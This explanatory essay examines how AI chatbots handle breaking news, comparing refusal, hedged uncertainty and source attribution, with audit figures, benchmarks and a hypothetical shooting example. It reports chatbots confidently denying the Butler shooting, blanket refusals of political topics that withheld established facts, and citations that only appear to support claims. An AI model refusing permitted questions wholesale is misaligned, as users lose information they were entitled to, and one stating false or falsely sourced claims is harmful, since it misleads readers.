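On 13 July 2024 a gunman opened fire at Donald Trump's election rally in Butler, Pennsylvania. The Washington Post's *A week of nonstop breaking political news stumps AI chatbots* (2024) describes how several chatbots responded in the following hours. Meta AI replied that it had nothing recent or credible about an assassination attempt. ChatGPT called rumours of an attempt misinformation, and five hours after the shooting it still denied that one had taken place. Perplexity, which could search the web, answered "Was Trump shot?" with "there are no reports of Trump or anyone else being shot or injured".

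Meta AI's reply was unhelpful, but a user could infer from it that the chatbot didn't have the answer. ChatGPT and Perplexity made confident false statements about an event that had just happened. Under the threshold rule, a denial needs the same confidence as any other answer, even if it may look cautious because it avoids repeating a rumour. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Post that ChatGPT was not a real-time product. The model probably found nothing about the shooting in its data and treated this as evidence that nothing had happened. By the next day, ChatGPT had the facts right and referred users to other sources for the latest.

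The Post's other tests that month showed a different weakness in chatbots that companies had told to decline questions by topic. Gemini answered questions about politics with a standard line that it couldn't help with elections and political figures. After Trump picked J.D. Vance as his running mate, Meta AI correctly named Vance, then replaced the answer with a link to voting information. When President Biden left the race on 21 July, Microsoft's Copilot correctly confirmed it almost immediately but would not say who was running for president. These refusals had little to do with how sure the chatbot was. They withheld well-established facts along with doubtful ones, which left users without answers and gave them very little protection against errors.

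### NewsGuard's audits

Chatbots have since become much more likely to answer. The most quoted evidence on how this affects accuracy comes from NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sites and tracks false claims online. Its researchers test the leading chatbots with false claims from the news and record whether each reply repeats the claim, debunks it or does neither. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that non-responses fell from 31% in August 2024 to 0% in August 2025, while the share of replies repeating the falsehood rose from 18% to 35%. NewsGuard describes a structural trade-off in which chatbots stopped declining once they could search the web, but began to draw on unreliable pages, some of which propagandists had written for chatbots to use.

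NewsGuard's audit of June 2025, when the Israel–Iran war began and two Minnesota lawmakers were shot, falls in between. The debunking rates for the two Augusts are 100 percent minus the published figures.

| Audit | Repeated the false claim | Did not respond | Debunked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

The last column shows that debunking also increased. Between the two Augusts, chatbots' rate of correct debunkings rose by 14 percentage points and their rate of repeated falsehoods rose by 17. Whether they got worse overall depends on how much harm a falsehood does. If a repeated falsehood does as much harm as a debunking does good, the 2024 chatbots score slightly higher, by 33 points to 30. If it does three times as much harm, they score −3 and the 2025 chatbots score −40. The 2025 chatbots score higher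 only if a falsehood does less than about 0.8 times as much harm as a debunking does good. This supports caution for damaging claims, although when falsehoods count triple, a chatbot that never answered would score 0, higher than both.

The figures for individual chatbots don't fit NewsGuard's explanation well. The Decoder reports that Perplexity debunked every claim in August 2024 but a year later repeated almost half of them. Perplexity wasn't refusing to answer in 2024, so a drop in refusals can't explain the change. The cause may have been its choice of sources or a harder set of claims. Claude's rate of false answers stayed at 10% over the year, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation*, although by the end no chatbot was declining to answer. A chatbot can evidently stop refusing without repeating more falsehoods.

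The audits are also small. The August 2025 round used ten false claims, each in three styles of prompt (Euronews, 2025). With 30 replies per chatbot, one reply changes a score by more than three percentage points, and Gemini's rise from 7% to 17% is a difference of three replies. Using a different set of ten claims each time could produce much of the change between audits. NewsGuard words a third of the prompts to get around a chatbot's safeguards, which a worried person asking about an attack wouldn't do. It also sells data on unreliable sites and false claims, so it has a commercial interest in results that suggest AI companies need such data.

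The audit's most serious limitation as evidence about refusals is that it tests chatbots only on false claims, so a chatbot that denied everything would get a perfect score. ChatGPT denied that the Butler shooting had happened, although it had, and the audit gives credit for that kind of reply. The audit can show how often chatbots spread falsehoods, but not how much true news they would have withheld by being more careful.

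Results from 2026 are somewhat better. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) puts the January rate at more than 28% for 11 chatbots, about the same as in June 2025. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), from the American broadcaster NPR, describes a July test that NPR and NewsGuard ran with different questions. For each of 15 false stories that Russia, China or Iran had spread, they wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true. Six chatbots with web access debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had actually shelled, all six corrected the premise. A chatbot that declined to discuss the monastery would have left the user believing that Ukraine had bombed it.

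The July experiment used no hostile prompts and counted muddled replies as failures, so its failure rate of about a quarter isn't directly comparable with the earlier figures. Google objected that such queries are rare and that many of the answers counted as failures gave users useful context and links.

### Whether models abstain when they should

A policy of abstaining when unsure works only if models can carry it out. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues at Meta, 2025) is the largest public test of whether they can. It uses 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright, for example because the answer is unknown, or because the question assumes something false or leaves out a necessary detail. One category, called "stale", covers recent events whose outcome the training data can't contain. The test measured how often each of 20 models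 abstained when it should have.

Scores for abstaining ranged from nearly perfect on one set of plainly unknowable questions to nearly zero on medical questions that lacked key details about the patient. Model size made little difference, with the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama abstaining about equally well (parameters are the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). On questions about events after the cutoff, models that gave more right answers on the set's other questions tended to be worse at abstaining.

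Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and found that abstention fell by 24% on average. The written reasoning often included doubts, but the final answer was definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models could internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but failed to explicitly refuse the unsolvable ones. If that holds for news, getting models to report doubts they already register may be part of the remedy.

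Kirichenko and colleagues counted a reply as abstaining even if it only expressed uncertainty or added a caveat, so the low scores mean that models often didn't hedge at all. When models did abstain, they were usually right to, which made excessive refusal a smaller problem in this test. A system prompt that described when not to answer raised abstention without adding many needless refusals. This suggests that developers could improve abstention a fair amount with instructions alone. An automatic grader scored the replies and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

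The models tested in AbstentionBench, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are now several generations old. *Twin Worlds* (2026) still calls reliable abstention challenging, but bases this largely on AbstentionBench and Kalai's work. More recent figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the firm Artificial Analysis. It reports a "hallucination rate", which measures how often a model answers wrongly when it should have admitted ignorance. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines this rate as wrong answers divided by all answers that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals.

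In autumn 2026 the leading models differed widely in how often they gave wrong answers to questions they could not get right. Artificial Analysis lists rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. OpenAI's rate had earlier fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, released in September (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

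A model can have a low hallucination rate without refusing most questions. Google's Carbon also had the best net score, 54, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Together with its 11% hallucination rate, this implies that it got about 59% of the questions right and only about 5% wrong, and abstained on the rest. AbstentionBench's pessimistic conclusion therefore looks out of date for questions of this kind.

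Questions about breaking news differ from those in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test designed to measure what a model can recall without searching. The test's questions have settled answers in authoritative sources, and a model does well by detecting gaps in its own memory. After an attack, the assistant has a page that states a name or a number, but nobody yet knows whether it is right.

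Telling a model the penalty for mistakes doesn't fully solve the problem either. In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues gave 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 and stated the scoring rule with each question. The models declined to answer more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. When the penalty for an error was equivalent to 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have beaten them.

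The researchers got better results by having each model answer twice and abstain if its two answers disagreed. With no scoring rule in the question, GPT-5's right answers fell from 49% to 42%, but the published scores imply that its wrong answers fell from 44% to about 14%. The check is less reliable for breaking news because both answers can repeat the same false report. In the station example, an assistant that searches twice will probably find reports of two gunmen both times.

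### What silence costs

The main objection to declining is that people ask about an attack because they need to know something, sometimes urgently. A user near the station may want to know whether the gunman is still at large or which roads are closed. If the assistant declines, they still need the answer. Jevin West of the University of Washington told The Washington Post that an "information vacuum" often follows a news event and that people turn to social media and search engines to fill it. In the station example, the false name is on social media. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026), which tests models on the kinds of questions that citizens' advice services handle, similarly criticizes assistants that abstain too much, since their users have to find the information themselves.

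A refusal may send users to a worse source, though how many depends on what readers do next. Even when they turn to a search engine, refusing isn't automatically safer, since chatbots in the NPR experiment left false stories unchallenged less often than search results did.

Withholding only individual claims answers much of this objection. An assistant that withholds a suspect's name can still pass on an evacuation notice and link to the police, and it should do so early if the threshold for sharing protective information is low. The objection remains strong against refusing whole topics, as assistants did in 2024 when they turned down questions about road closures as well as requests for a name.

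Waiting for confirmation has a second drawback, which is harder to avoid. It assumes that somebody trustworthy will confirm the facts soon and that the user will ask again. After a military strike, the only officials with access to the site may belong to the side that fired, and they may announce something false, as in the monastery case. Officials can also be wrong in good faith for weeks, as they were about the World Trade Center toll. An assistant that waited for them would have withheld the newspapers' more accurate figures.

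## The case for answering with stated uncertainty

An assistant that declines uncertain claims must either pass on or withhold each claim it finds, which throws away useful information. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a second gunman is loose near the station. Nobody should report a second gunman as fact, but a person about to walk home past the station would want to know about the possibility and would probably stay indoors. A relative following the news from another country could reasonably ignore it.

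Under the threshold rule, the developer must guess how much a wrong answer would harm a user it knows nothing about. Stating how likely a claim is leaves most of that judgement to the user, who knows whether they are near the station. It is also more honest. If a hospital source has counted four bodies, an assistant understates the evidence by saying "I don't know how many died" and overstates it by saying "four people are dead".

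### OpenAI's rules for hedging

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave, includes detailed rules for hedging (OpenAI, 2025). Its rule of thumb is that a model should mention uncertainty whenever the uncertainty would, or should, influence what the user does. The warning should be more explicit when the doubt is greater or a wrong answer could do more damage.

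OpenAI expects its models to reduce their uncertainty before answering, if they can. In one example, a user asks for the population of Paraguay. The model should search the web and give a dated estimate, and it breaks the rules if it presents the 2022 census figure as current. When numbers are uncertain, models should use round figures, ranges and words like "about" or "or more". Otherwise they should hedge in ordinary language ("I think", "if my sources are correct") and give their confidence as a percentage only when asked.

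The same section ranks the possible results of a question, from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

A hedge doesn't excuse an error. OpenAI counts a wrong answer that begins with "I believe it's" as a violation, though a milder one than the same answer without the hedge.

OpenAI has revised the Spec several times since. In August 2026, it clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). A larger revision on 29 October 2026 reorganised the Spec around five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of them is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, according to Newsroom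 America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The revision also dropped much of the detailed style guidance, so the 2025 rules are a better guide to OpenAI's reasoning than to the current wording. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

### When a hedge beats silence

OpenAI's ranking has no numbers, but adding some shows why hedging is attractive for early news. The values below are invented, except for the penalty of 3 for a confident error, which comes from the earlier illustration of the threshold rule.

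| Result | Value |
|---|---|
| Confident and right | 1 |
| Hedged and right | 0.7 |
| No answer | 0 |
| Hedged and wrong | −0.7 |
| Confident and wrong | −3 |

If the chance of being right is p, a confident answer scores p − 3(1 − p) on average and a hedged one scores 0.7p − 0.7(1 − p). The hedged answer beats silence once p passes 0.5, and the confident answer beats the hedged one only when p passes about 0.88. If the assistant couldn't hedge, it would have to stay silent until p reached 0.75.

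For an early claim with a 60% chance of being true, hedging is worth 0.14, compared with 0 for silence and −0.6 for a flat assertion. The gain over silence is small, but it applies to much of what an assistant finds in the first hours.

The weak point is the −0.7 for a hedged error, which depends on the hedge removing about three-quarters of the harm. If readers skip the hedge, a hedged error still scores −3. The hedged answer is then worth −0.78, which is worse than silence and slightly worse than a flat assertion. Only experiments with readers can establish how much harm hedges prevent, and the amount probably varies with the claim.

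### Three sources of doubt

An assistant can be unsure about the station shooting for three reasons. It may lack knowledge or have misread a page. The reports may be wrong. Or the event may still be changing, so a figure that is correct now will be wrong by tonight.

OpenAI's 2025 list of the causes of uncertainty covers gaps in a model's knowledge or reasoning and information that is outdated because of the knowledge cutoff or quickly changing circumstances. It doesn't list unreliable sources separately, although the sample phrase "if my sources are correct" alludes to them. Unreliable sources are often the biggest of these three problems in breaking news.

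Much research on uncertainty in language models tries to measure a model's internal confidence. A model writes by giving each candidate for the next token (a word or part of a word) a probability, then choosing one. Researchers can average the probabilities of the chosen tokens, or ask the model the same question many times and count how often its answers agree.

Both methods measure how likely the model is to give this answer, based on the text it was given. In the station example, where five articles repeat one witness, the token "two" will get a very high probability, and researchers who ask 20 times will probably get "two" every time. That confidence accurately reflects what the articles say, but it is very weak evidence of how many gunmen there were.

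Some invented numbers for the death toll show how far apart the three doubts can be. Say the assistant is 98% sure that it has read the agency's report correctly. There is a 92% chance that the hospital source is right, and a 20% chance that the toll will still be 4 tomorrow. If any error makes the answer wrong, the chance that "4 people died" will match tomorrow's count is

0.98 × 0.92 × 0.20 ≈ 0.18

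An assistant that reported its internal confidence would put this at 98%. If it says "at least 4", a rising toll no longer makes the statement false, and the chance of being right increases to about 90% (0.98 × 0.92). Adding "at least" improves that chance more than any improvement in the model's reading could.

Training data contains plenty of evidence that hospital staff count the dead more accurately than bystanders do and that confirmed death tolls tend to rise. A model can use this evidence to estimate how likely a claim is, as well as reporting its confidence in its own answer. Because the estimate is a judgement about sources and events, developers can't read it off token probabilities and have to test it against what actually happened.

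### Calibration and the Brier score

Such a test needs a way to score probabilities. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often claims prove true. If an assistant gives each of a hundred claims a 70% chance of being true and about seventy are, it is well calibrated at that level. If only fifty are true, it is overconfident.

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for checking weather forecasts, turns this into a number. For each claim, subtract the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false) from the stated probability and square the result. The Brier score is the average over all the claims:

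Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

Zero is perfect, and 1 means total certainty in the wrong direction every time.

Three hypothetical assistants each make three forecasts about the station shooting after 90 minutes. The next day, the police count is 5, which settles every forecast. Each cell gives the stated probability, followed by the squared error.

| Forecast | Outcome | Careful assistant | Overconfident assistant | Assistant that always answers 50% |
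|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 4 people have died | True | 0.9 → 0.01 | 1.0 → 0.00 | 0.5 → 0.25 |
| The count will be above 4 tomorrow | True | 0.7 → 0.09 | 0.1 → 0.81 | 0.5 → 0.25 |
| At least 7 people have died | False | 0.2 → 0.04 | 0.7 → 0.49 | 0.5 → 0.25 |
| Brier score | | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.25 |

The overconfident assistant gets the best possible score on the first forecast but the worst score overall, because it treated the hospital's lower bound as a final count and accepted an unsourced figure. Three forecasts about one event prove very little, since a single surprise can affect all of them. A serious test needs forecasts about many separate events.

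The Brier score also rewards honesty, because an assistant can't improve its expected score by sounding more or less sure than it is. If it believes a claim with probability p and states probability q, its expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². This is lowest, and therefore best, when q equals p. With a belief of 0.6, stating 0.6 gives an expected score of 0.24, stating 0.5 gives 0.25, and claiming certainty gives 0.40.

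An answer needs more than good calibration to be useful. Of the rumours in Zubiaga's sample that turned out true or false, 70% were true. An assistant that attached "70% likely" to every one of them would be perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't help readers tell the true rumours from the false ones. Its Brier score would be 0.21, only a little better than if it always answered 50%. To do much better, it would have to judge each claim by its own evidence and give higher probabilities to the true ones.

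OpenAI's preference for words over percentages makes all this harder to check. "It might be" could mean 30% or 60%, and nobody can compute a Brier score until someone assigns it a number. Ordinary users probably find words easier to read in a short answer, but a developer who wants to know whether those words are justified needs the probabilities they stand for.

### Whether hedging words match a model's confidence

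The argument so far assumes that an assistant will sound unsure when it is unsure. Yona, Aharoni and Geva tested this in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024). They sampled repeated answers to factual questions and checked whether models sounded less decisive when their answers were less consistent. Gemini and GPT models of the time usually answered decisively even when their repeated answers contradicted each other. Prompts that asked for uncertainty produced hedges, but the hedges poorly matched how consistent the answers were.

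Liu, Yona and colleagues repeated the exercise with many more models, datasets and prompts in *MetaFaith* (2025), and again the models' stated confidence largely failed to match their internal confidence. Standard prompts improved the match only slightly, while prompts modelled on how people reflect on their own thinking improved it by up to 61%. Some existing methods for making stated confidence fit a model's accuracy made it fit the model's internal confidence less well.

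That last result is possible because matching the facts and matching the model's own confidence are different goals. Suppose a model is internally 95% confident about a type of claim but is right only 60% of the time. Saying "I'm almost sure" would accurately report its confidence but mislead the reader. "Probably" would fit the facts better, though it would understate the model's confidence. For breaking news, matching the facts matters more. A model that perfectly expressed its internal confidence would still say it was almost sure about the two gunmen, because five articles agree.

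OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a target that production models don't yet fully meet. The post lists calibrated expression of uncertainty among the behaviours that often need their own training techniques and fail in their own ways. It also says that trust in more autonomous systems will increasingly depend on skills such as communicating uncertainty well.

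### Whether models revise their estimates

A hedged answer also has to change as evidence arrives. After the police announce that there was one gunman, an assistant should treat a second as very unlikely. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) introduces EVOLVECAST, a test of how well models make such updates.

The researchers took yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, and kept those with at least 100 individual forecasts. They treated a substantial comment under a question as a sign that news had come out, and searched for a matching article from the week before. This produced 1,613 pairs of a question and a news item. They recorded each model's confidence with only the question and again with the headline material added, stating the date in the prompt both times. They then compared the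 change in each model's confidence with the change in the Metaculus community's forecast over the same period.

The models changed their estimates too little after the news. When they rated likelihood on a scale of 1 to 10, the best model matched the direction of the change in human forecasts (up, down or no change) in 35% of cases, and the worst did so in 22%. Random guessing among the three options would match about a third of the time, so the paper's summary that models often track the right direction is generous. On average, the models' estimates were further from the human forecasts after the news than before it.

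The coarse scale may explain part of the shortfall, since a model can move only in large steps while a crowd can shift by one percentage point. But confidence computed from token probabilities, which has no such steps, did no better. Models did improve, with a best score of 49%, when the researchers asked them whether the news should raise, lower or not change the forecast, instead of asking for probabilities. This suggests that the models could partly recognise what the news implied but couldn't turn it into a consistent pair of estimates.

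Giving the models the whole sequence of updates in date order, instead of only the latest one, didn't help, and the two larger reasoning models did worse. The one that had scored 49% on the direction question fell to 44%. Yuan and colleagues think that longer inputs may distract the models, or that the models may give old and new items equal weight, where a human forecaster would discount the old ones. Adding the human forecast to the prompt made no measurable difference.

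The result about extra news is the most worrying for an assistant that retrieves reports of an attack. A search a day after the station shooting will return the police statement along with many of the first articles, which wrongly reported two gunmen, and far more pages may contain the error than the correction. If the model gives every page equal weight, it will hedge about a question the police have settled.

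EVOLVECAST can't show how likely this is with current products. All six models it tested had only 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and today's leading assistants are much more capable. Its questions were about future events, which a single news item seldom settles, whereas a police statement often settles a question about an arrest or a death toll. It also measured the models against a human crowd, so a model that judged the news better than the crowd would have lost points. Repeating the study with current models and claims about events that have already happened would be more informative.

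### Specific and blanket hedges

Readers can learn much more from one answer than from another that is equally cautious. "The number of gunmen is unconfirmed; one witness said two" identifies the doubtful claim and gives the reason for the doubt, while "details may change" does neither. The first answer also lets the reader work out what would settle the matter, such as a second witness or a police statement. Somebody near the station learns from it that there may be a second attacker, but that the evidence for one is thin.

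The warning "details may change" is true of every breaking story, so it gives the reader no reason to doubt one detail more than another. It also covers only one of the three sources of doubt, since it suggests that the facts will change, not that some reports are already false. It may still help a reader who hadn't realised that the story was new. But adding it is like always answering 50%, which avoids the worst errors but never helps anyone choose between two claims.

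For the station shooting, the sources of doubt call for different wording:

| What is in doubt | Why | A specific hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the assistant has the latest news | The model's own knowledge | "The newest report I found is 20 minutes old." |
| Whether 7 people died | Quality of the report | "The outlet gives no source for this figure." |
| Whether there were two gunmen | Quality of the reports | "This seems to come from a single witness." |
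| What the final toll will be | The event is still changing | "At least 4 have died, and the number may rise." |

OpenAI made a similar distinction in its 2025 rules, using the example of a user who asks why Acme wants to buy XYZ. The approved answer gives the reported and possible reasons and adds that neither company has confirmed anything. OpenAI rejects an answer that states the reason as fact. It also rejects one that says only that the reason is hard to know and everything is speculation, even though nothing in that answer is false.

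### How this view answers the station question

An assistant that followed this approach would reply with something like this:

> "It's very likely that at least 4 people have died, and the number will probably rise. One outlet reports 7, but I'm doubtful because it gives no source. I don't know whether there was one gunman or two, since the reports of a second seem to rest on a single witness. If you're nearby, it's safest to assume there could still be danger. Police haven't said who did it, and I don't know either."

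The first two sentences express the careful assistant's forecasts of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 in words. The whole answer still looks sound the next day, when the toll is 5 and it is clear there was one gunman. Unlike the careful refusal, it gives the user a usable minimum for the death toll, a reason to distrust the higher figure if they see it elsewhere, and a warning that could affect where they go. The forecast that the toll will rise also helps a user who leaves the conversation before the count reaches 5 and never sees a correction.

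### Hedges that stop working

People complain about warnings that appear on everything, and they stop noticing them. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-5.3 Instant would use fewer unnecessary caveats, among other changes that it said reflected user feedback. This could help, because removing needless caveats makes the remaining ones more noticeable. But training a model to caveat less in general could also remove the caveats that matter in the hours after an attack. OpenAI's announcement gives no figures by topic, so readers can't tell from it which happened.

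OpenAI's 2025 Spec also classed hedging as a guideline, among its weakest instructions, so a user could override it just by implying a different preference. Somebody who types "just give me the number" has arguably done that. The best protection is to build the doubt into the claim itself, because "at least 4" is still a short answer and the user's request gives no reason to drop "at least".

Where a qualifier appears matters as much as how it is worded. The 2025 Spec allowed a model that is unsure of a large part of its answer to put the qualifier near the relevant part or at the end. The end is a poor place in breaking news because many people read only one line. In NPR's July 2026 test, Meta AI put a caveat in its sixth paragraph, and NPR's own live blog had the same weakness in its Giffords coverage. A hedge in the same sentence as the claim also stays with the claim when someone copies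 the sentence into a message.

Even a carefully worded and well-placed hedge can't prevent the harm of repeating an accused person's name. The calculation in favour of hedging relied on the assumption that a hedge removes most of the harm of an error. That is plausible for a death toll, since a reader who treats a toll of 7 as doubtful loses little when it proves to be 5. It's much less plausible for an accusation, because strangers who are only half convinced can still search for the accused person and harass them.

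The false accusation of Sunil Tripathi is a warning about relying on stated uncertainty, because most of the early tweets about him were hedged. Nobody can prove that this speculation made the later surge of false tweets worse, but the hedges clearly didn't stop it.

OpenAI's ranking gives the right result in this case if a developer takes it seriously, because it places a hedged wrong answer below no answer. When a claim is likely to be false and hedging would do little to reduce the harm, the assistant should leave it out. Someone who favours stated uncertainty can accept this without giving up the rest of the view. The assistant would hedge about the death toll and the number of gunmen, and say plainly that it doesn't know who carried out the attack.

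## The case for reporting who says what

A stated probability is only as good as the assistant's judgement, which users can't inspect. Naming the source gives them evidence to judge for themselves. "Police say four people are dead" can be true even if the final count is five, because it is a statement about what the police said. It also helps users decide how seriously to take the number, since most people have a view on how far to trust the police.

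Attributions are also easy to check. If an assistant attributes a figure to the police, someone can confirm the attribution by reading the police statement. Checking whether the assistant's 70% forecasts are well calibrated takes longer, because a developer has to wait for the outcomes of many forecasts. Attribution also lets the user know whose correction to look for if the police later revise their figure.

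Reporting who says what is most valuable when no trustworthy source will confirm what happened. After a military strike, the army that fired and the people it hit may give opposite accounts for weeks. An assistant that attributes each account can report both within the hour. One that waits for confirmation has nothing to report, and one that gives each account a probability is guessing about a site that no independent observer has visited.

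Political claims raise the same problem. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a guide by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (an alliance of public broadcasters), gives an example. Radio-Canada asked Microsoft's Copilot how Donald Trump had calculated his tariffs, and Copilot gave the White House's explanation as fact, although several economists had refuted it. Adding "the White House says" would have made the answer accurate.

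### What a full attribution contains

Attribution for early reports needs more than a name in front of the claim, which is often all it includes. A full attribution has four parts.

| Part | What goes wrong without it | For the death toll at the station |
|---|---|---|
| The original speaker | An outlet gets the credit for somebody else's claim | "A hospital source told a news agency that at least 4 people are dead." |
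| The time | An old figure looks current | "That was 90 minutes after the shooting." |
| How the speaker knows | Hearsay looks like first-hand knowledge | "The agency doesn't say whether the source works in the emergency department." |
| Which reports disagree | One account looks like the only one | "Another outlet reports 7 but names no source." |

Assistants often credit a claim to the outlet that published it instead of the person who made it. In one of the EBU's examples, Copilot credited the German broadcaster ZDF with an analysis showing that climate change had raised the risk of forest fires around Los Angeles. The claim came from Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London, and ZDF had only reported it. After an attack, this mistake turns "a witness told the BBC" into "the BBC says", which is a much stronger claim.

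The present-tense sentence "Police say four people are dead" becomes false when the police announce a fifth death. Giving the time, as in "police said at 4 p.m. that four people were dead," keeps the statement true.

The EBU's list of common failures doesn't include failing to say how a source knows something, yet that information would have done the most to prevent the false report of Gabrielle Giffords' death. "A congressional source says she has died" was accurate but nearly worthless, because the source was only repeating hearsay.

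### Why a link is not enough

Most assistants already include links in their answers, but few people follow them. According to Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through. The rest see only the answer itself, so links alone don't tell them who made a claim.

A link may also lead to a page several steps removed from the person who made the claim. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the study on which the toolkit draws, gives an example. Google's Gemini attributed a claim about Elon Musk to a Wikipedia page, without linking to it. The Wikipedia page attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled article in Le Monde, so a reader who followed every step would still not have learned who said it.

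Listing many links doesn't help either. When the Norwegian broadcaster NRK asked how many people had died in an earthquake in Myanmar, Perplexity listed 19 web addresses and referred to three of them in its answer. A link to one outlet also doesn't show readers that another outlet disagrees.

Links are still necessary, because without one the user can't easily check an attribution. They supplement the sentence that says who is speaking and how they know.

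### Five articles, one witness

Attribution matters most when several reports share an origin, and a calculation shows how much. Suppose the assistant initially believes there is a 30% chance that there were two gunmen at the station. Suppose also that a witness has a 60% chance of reporting two gunmen if there were two, and a 20% chance if there was one.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, is simplest with odds. A 30% chance means odds of 0.30 to 0.70, or about 0.43. One witness multiplies the odds by 3:

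0.43 × 3 ≈ 1.29, which is a probability of 1.29 / 2.29 ≈ 56%

An assistant that counts five articles as five independent witnesses multiplies by 3 five times:

0.43 × 3⁵ = 0.43 × 243 ≈ 104, which is a probability of about 99%

| Articles counted as independent | Probability of two gunmen |
|---|---|
| 1 | 56% |
| 2 | 79% |
| 3 | 92% |
| 5 | 99% |

The correct probability is 56%. Outlets that copy a witness's account will publish it whether it is true or false, so each extra article leaves the odds unchanged. If each of the four copying outlets did a little checking of its own, and so multiplied the odds by 1.1, the probability would rise only to about 65%.

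If there is a 56% chance that a second gunman exists, an assistant should hedge, while at 99% it would state it as fact. If the claim named a man instead, 99% would just pass the threshold for naming anyone set in the case for declining.

An assistant often can't tell whether five articles share a source, but it doesn't need to be sure. If it thinks there is an even chance that the five are independent, the probability of two gunmen is about 59%, far closer to the 56% for a single source than to the 99% for five independent ones. The probability stays low because perfect agreement in the first hours is itself a sign of copying. Five independent witnesses would all report two gunmen only about 8% of the time, even if there were two (0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08), whereas five copies of one account always agree.

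AI systems can also cite machine-written answers as sources. The EBU's toolkit describes an answer about Greenland in which Gemini supported a claim by linking to a shared Gemini conversation.

The user doesn't need this arithmetic if the assistant writes "five outlets report two gunmen, but all of them quote the same witness".

### How this view answers the station question

An assistant that followed this approach would reply with something like this:

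> "A hospital source told a news agency that at least 4 people are dead. Another outlet reports 7 dead but gives no source. Five outlets report two gunmen, all quoting the same witness, and I found no police statement on how many there were. I found no official or news organisation that has named an attacker. This is what had been published 90 minutes after the shooting."

Every sentence is still true the next day, and the user can check each one without taking the assistant's word for anything.

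Unlike the hedged answer, this one doesn't warn that the toll will probably rise, and it leaves someone near the station to work out for themselves that a second gunman is a real possibility. People in danger may not want to weigh sources. An assistant can also add a line of advice, or a judgement such as "I'd give more weight to the hospital's figure", and for most users the combination would be better than either approach alone.

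Once the police have said how many gunmen there were, the assistant shouldn't go on presenting the one-gunman and two-gunman accounts as equally credible. A good update would be "police say there was one gunman; the early reports of two came from a single witness".

### How accurately assistants credit news sources

The EBU and BBC study is the largest test of sourcing in news answers. In May and June 2025, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, editorialising and the separation of fact from opinion.

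Evaluators found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, compared with 20% for accuracy problems. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. In 54% of Gemini's answers, evaluators found phrases such as "according to Radio France" with no link or with a link to a different source. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of its answers.

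This is the worst way for attribution to fail, because the answer looks carefully attributed but isn't. The Finnish broadcaster Yle used the term "ceremonial citations" for references that make an answer look well researched but don't support it.

Assistants had particular trouble with changing stories. Even two months after the earthquake in Myanmar, 47% of answers about the death toll had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Yle attributes this to assistants combining articles from different dates, which happens when a system ignores the time of each report. In an extreme case, Copilot named Francis as the current pope and gave the date of his death in the same answer.

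The sourcing figures need some caution. Every question began with an instruction such as "Use BBC News sources where possible", which ordinary users rarely type. The EBU itself suggests that Gemini may have followed the instruction only by mentioning the broadcaster's name. The journalists were also grading how AI companies treated their own employers' work, and the EBU campaigns for stricter rules on those companies.

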